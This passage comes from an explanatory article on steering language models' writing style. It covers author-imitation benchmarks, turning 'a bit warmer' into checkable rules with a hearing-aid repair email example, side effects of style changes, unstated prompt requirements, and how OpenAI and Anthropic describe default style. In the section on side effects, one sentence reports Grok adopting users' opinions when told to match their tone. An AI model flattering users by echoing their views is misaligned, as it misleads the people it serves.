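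*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) compared giving a model examples of a writer's style with giving it a written description. The open model Qwen 3 32B wrote posts in the style of each of 50 bloggers, and LUAR scored how similar the results were to the bloggers' real posts.

| Texts compared with a blogger's posts | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 |
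| Model with five sample posts | 0.508 |
| Model with a written style profile | 0.502 |
| Model with samples and contrasting authors | 0.494 |
| Model with no information about the blogger | 0.484 |

Examples and descriptions worked about equally well, but with either one, the model's writing was still less like the blogger's than a random other blogger's was. The model did vary its own style depending on whom it was imitating, as LUAR usually scored two of its texts as more alike when they imitated the same blogger than when they imitated different ones.

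Both studies rely on LUAR, so they aren't fully independent, and its similarity scores may not match what readers notice. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given examples of ordinary people's writing could partly imitate their news articles and emails, but had more trouble with informal blogs and forum posts.

Fine-tuning seems to work better than examples in the prompt for small models too. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, tested both on personalized headlines, paper titles and tweets. For paper titles, Qwen3-8B scored 0.372 with five examples in the prompt and 0.461 after fine-tuning. The score measures word overlap with the author's real title, which reflects content as well as style, so this is only indirect evidence. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) cites earlier work in which an 800-million-parameter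 model trained specifically to represent authors' styles imitated particular users better than GPT-4 did from a few examples.

None of these tests repeats the 2025 experiment with human judges and the leading models of late 2026, which might make better use of examples.

### Turning "a bit warmer" into rules

Most people who ask for a style want something simpler than a novelist's voice, such as an email that is lighter, more formal or a bit warmer. But these words have no fixed scale. A message that seems formal to a teenager may seem casual to a judge, and "a bit" could mean one friendly word or a new opening paragraph. "Be concise" has the same problem.

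A developer could try to replace such a word with checkable rules. Suppose a shop has written to a customer named Priya: "The repair of your hearing aid will take two more weeks because a part is out of stock." The shop wants the message to be a bit warmer, and the developer writes five rules:

- Start with the customer's first name.
- Use "you" or "your" at least twice.
- Apologise or say thank you.
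- Use at least one contraction, such as "we're".
- Add no more than 15 words.

A model could answer: "Priya, we're so sorry! Thank you for your patience! A part for your hearing aid is out of stock, so it'll take two more weeks. You'll hear from us then!"

This message follows every rule and adds only 12 words. But it sounds like a cheerful template, and the last sentence contains an accidental joke about the customer's hearing. The developer could ban exclamation marks and puns, which would fix this message but not one that goes wrong in a different way.

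A better message might be: "Priya, two more weeks is a long time to be without your hearing aid. We can lend you one while we wait for the part." It breaks two of the rules, since it has no apology or thanks and no contraction. It is warmer because it recognises what the delay means for Priya and offers to help. It also depends on the shop having hearing aids to lend, which the request didn't mention.

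Sawant's test produced a similar result on a larger scale. A language model extracted five style traits from each blogger's posts and turned them into yes-or-no questions. Texts that Qwen wrote from a style profile had 54.2% of the traits, compared with 42.7% for the bloggers' own posts, but Qwen's writing still didn't resemble theirs. The traits also changed a good deal when Sawant repeated the extraction.

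### Changing one feature changes others

Features of a style tend to occur together in human writing, so a model asked to change one may change several. In a severe case, the instruction to match users' tone led Grok to adopt their opinions as well. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured milder side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts and other texts, and tracked four features that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length.

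The researchers put each feature on a scale from 0 to 1. They used "slightly" in the prompt for changes smaller than 0.2 and "much" for changes larger than 0.5. They then measured whether the model had changed the requested features by the right amount and how much it had changed anything else.

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read, by 0.3, but no more formal. The model makes it 0.4 harder and also 0.3 more formal. The measures are then

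- error in the amount: (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.3 = 0.33
- side effects: 0.3 / √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6
- overall error: √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32

The first measure treats a change that is too small the same as one that is too large. The second is the share of the total change that was not requested.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change. The typical error fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Some error is unavoidable because the models couldn't know what the researchers meant by "slightly". Side effects barely improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest in its family, but its typical score was 0.718, meaning most of its changes still went in directions nobody had requested.

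When the researchers asked only for harder text, the model tended to make it more formal too. Its overall error was 0.404 when the prompt asked for both features to increase or both to decrease, and 0.535 when it asked for one feature to increase and the other to decrease. Writing can be harder but less formal, as in a long, rambling sentence full of slang and unusual words, but this is less common.

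More detailed prompts did little to reduce side effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding specific instructions and removing the request to leave everything else unchanged cut the error in the amount from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. The researchers then used reinforcement learning in a simpler test with two features. This reduced the average overall error from 0.300 to 0.119, almost entirely because the model got closer to the requested amount. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but this comparison unfairly favors the original model, which returned 13% of the texts unchanged and so produced no side effects in them.

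The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately included unusual combinations of requests, so ordinary users may run into the problem less often.

### What the prompt leaves out

The loan offer in the hearing aid example depended on a fact that the shop might have thought too obvious to mention. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle such omissions. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The requirements covered content, format and style. They then wrote prompts that stated ten of a task's requirements and left out the rest.

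In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, at 70.7%. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6%.

Relying on a model to guess unstated requirements is also risky because an update can change its behavior. After an update, drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

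Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models miss more requirements when given many at once. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. GPT-4o did especially badly on one style requirement, to use analogies and examples, where its compliance fell by 81.3%.

Yang and colleagues had more success by choosing which requirements to leave out of the prompt. A program tried different combinations and kept the prompts that led a Llama model to meet the most requirements, stated or not. These prompts were more than 40% shorter and improved the average result by 3.8%. The program could do this because every requirement had a test. Someone who wants a warmer email usually has no such tests and may discover a requirement only when an answer breaks it.

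### How companies describe style

Companies that make chat models face the same difficulty when they write down a default style. In a summary of an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". It also gave general formatting guidance, meant to keep answers clear and usable whether they contain bullet points, code or speech.

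Like "a bit warmer", these words have no fixed scale. The Model Spec partly makes up for this with examples, such as the realistic pirate, and users can override the defaults. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can reveal a clear departure, but someone still has to decide how much warmth is enough.

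Anthropic recommends giving the model reasons and examples. According to its *Claude 4 best practices*, Claude can generalise from an explanation, so a reason may cover cases the developer didn't foresee. In the hearing aid example, the developer could write, "The customer may be struggling without her hearing aid, so show that we understand and offer any help we have." That gives the model a reason to avoid the joke and to mention a loan, if it knows one is available. However, a reason doesn't always help. In the experiment with coding rules, an explanation made Claude Sonnet 5 less compliant.

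Examples can show a tone that is hard to describe, but a model may copy the wrong part of them. If three sample messages are all warm and all begin with "Sorry", the model may treat the apology as part of the style. Anthropic advises developers to vary their examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns, and to mark them with tags so that it can distinguish them from instructions. For the shop, one sample might begin with an apology, another with good news and a third with an offer of help. Anthropic also says that the style of the prompt can affect the reply, so a developer who wants plain paragraphs may do better to write the instructions in plain paragraphs.
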